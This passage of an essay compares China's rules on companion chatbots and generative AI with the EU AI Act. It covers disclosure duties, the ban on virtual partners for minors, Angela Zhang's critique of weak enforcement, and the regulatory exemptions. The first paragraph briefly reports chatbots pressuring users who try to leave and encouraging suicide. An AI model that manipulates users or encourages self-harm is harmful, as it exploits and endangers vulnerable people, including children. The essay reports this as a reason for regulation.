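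Her latest example is the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover chatbots that act as friends, relatives or lovers. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview with the centre's deputy secretary-general, Xin Yanyan, describes the main duties. Providers must tell users clearly that they are talking to AI. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and they need a guardian's separate consent to process the personal data of children under 14. Xin wants such rules partly because some chatbots pressure users who try to leave, and because chatbots have encouraged suicide in cases abroad.

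The EU's tiers protect children from companion chatbots less directly than the targeted Chinese rule does, at least on paper. A companion chatbot normally falls in the limited-risk tier, which requires little beyond disclosure. The Act prohibits exploiting a child's vulnerability, but only if this materially distorts the child's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission could not simply move companion chatbots into the high-risk tier, because private relationships are not among the areas listed in Annex III.

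Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that such rules do much in practice. Her early 2024 paper, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the 2023 Interim Measures and local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and serve mainly to reassure the industry. Her best evidence is how much regulators softened the Interim Measures between the draft and the final version. The draft required providers to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, but the final version requires them only to take appropriate steps. Regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content, and exempted AI that companies do not offer to the public.

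Under this exemption, the Interim Measures cover only one of the three products in the example, the shop's customer chatbot, because it serves the public. They don't cover the ad writer or the ranking tool, which the shop uses only internally. The EU regulates the ranking tool most strictly of the three, but China's main rules on generative AI would not apply to it. Chinese data protection law still would. Most AI used inside factories and offices is exempt in the same way.

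Angela Zhang also found that enforcement was lenient. By the time she wrote, nobody had used these laws to hold a Chinese AI company liable for AI-related infringements. Shenzhen and Shanghai had adopted risk-based rules in 2022, which required prior assessments for high-risk applications and set lighter duties for the rest. But neither city explained how to tell which applications were high-risk, so it was hard to establish that a company had broken the stricter rules.

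Her evidence is nearly three years old, and the new measures fit her theory less well. She considers control of political speech the main aim of the earlier rules, but a ban on virtual partners for minors does little to serve that aim and makes companies lose customers. It is not yet clear whether regulators will enforce the ban. Zhang Xin herself says that the principles still have to be turned into product features that somebody can audit, and that it is unclear how far a platform should intervene in a user's life.

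Flexibility can also make the law harder to predict. Angela Zhang thinks the "interim" status of many Chinese measures weakens the assurance businesses can take from them, and she recalls that the government's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 erased more than a trillion dollars of their market value. EU law should be more predictable, since companies can look up most of their duties in a published list years in advance, but the Omnibus has weakened this advantage. Companies that had spent money preparing for the August 2026 deadline got confirmation only weeks beforehand that it had moved, while competitors that had done nothing got at least sixteen more months.
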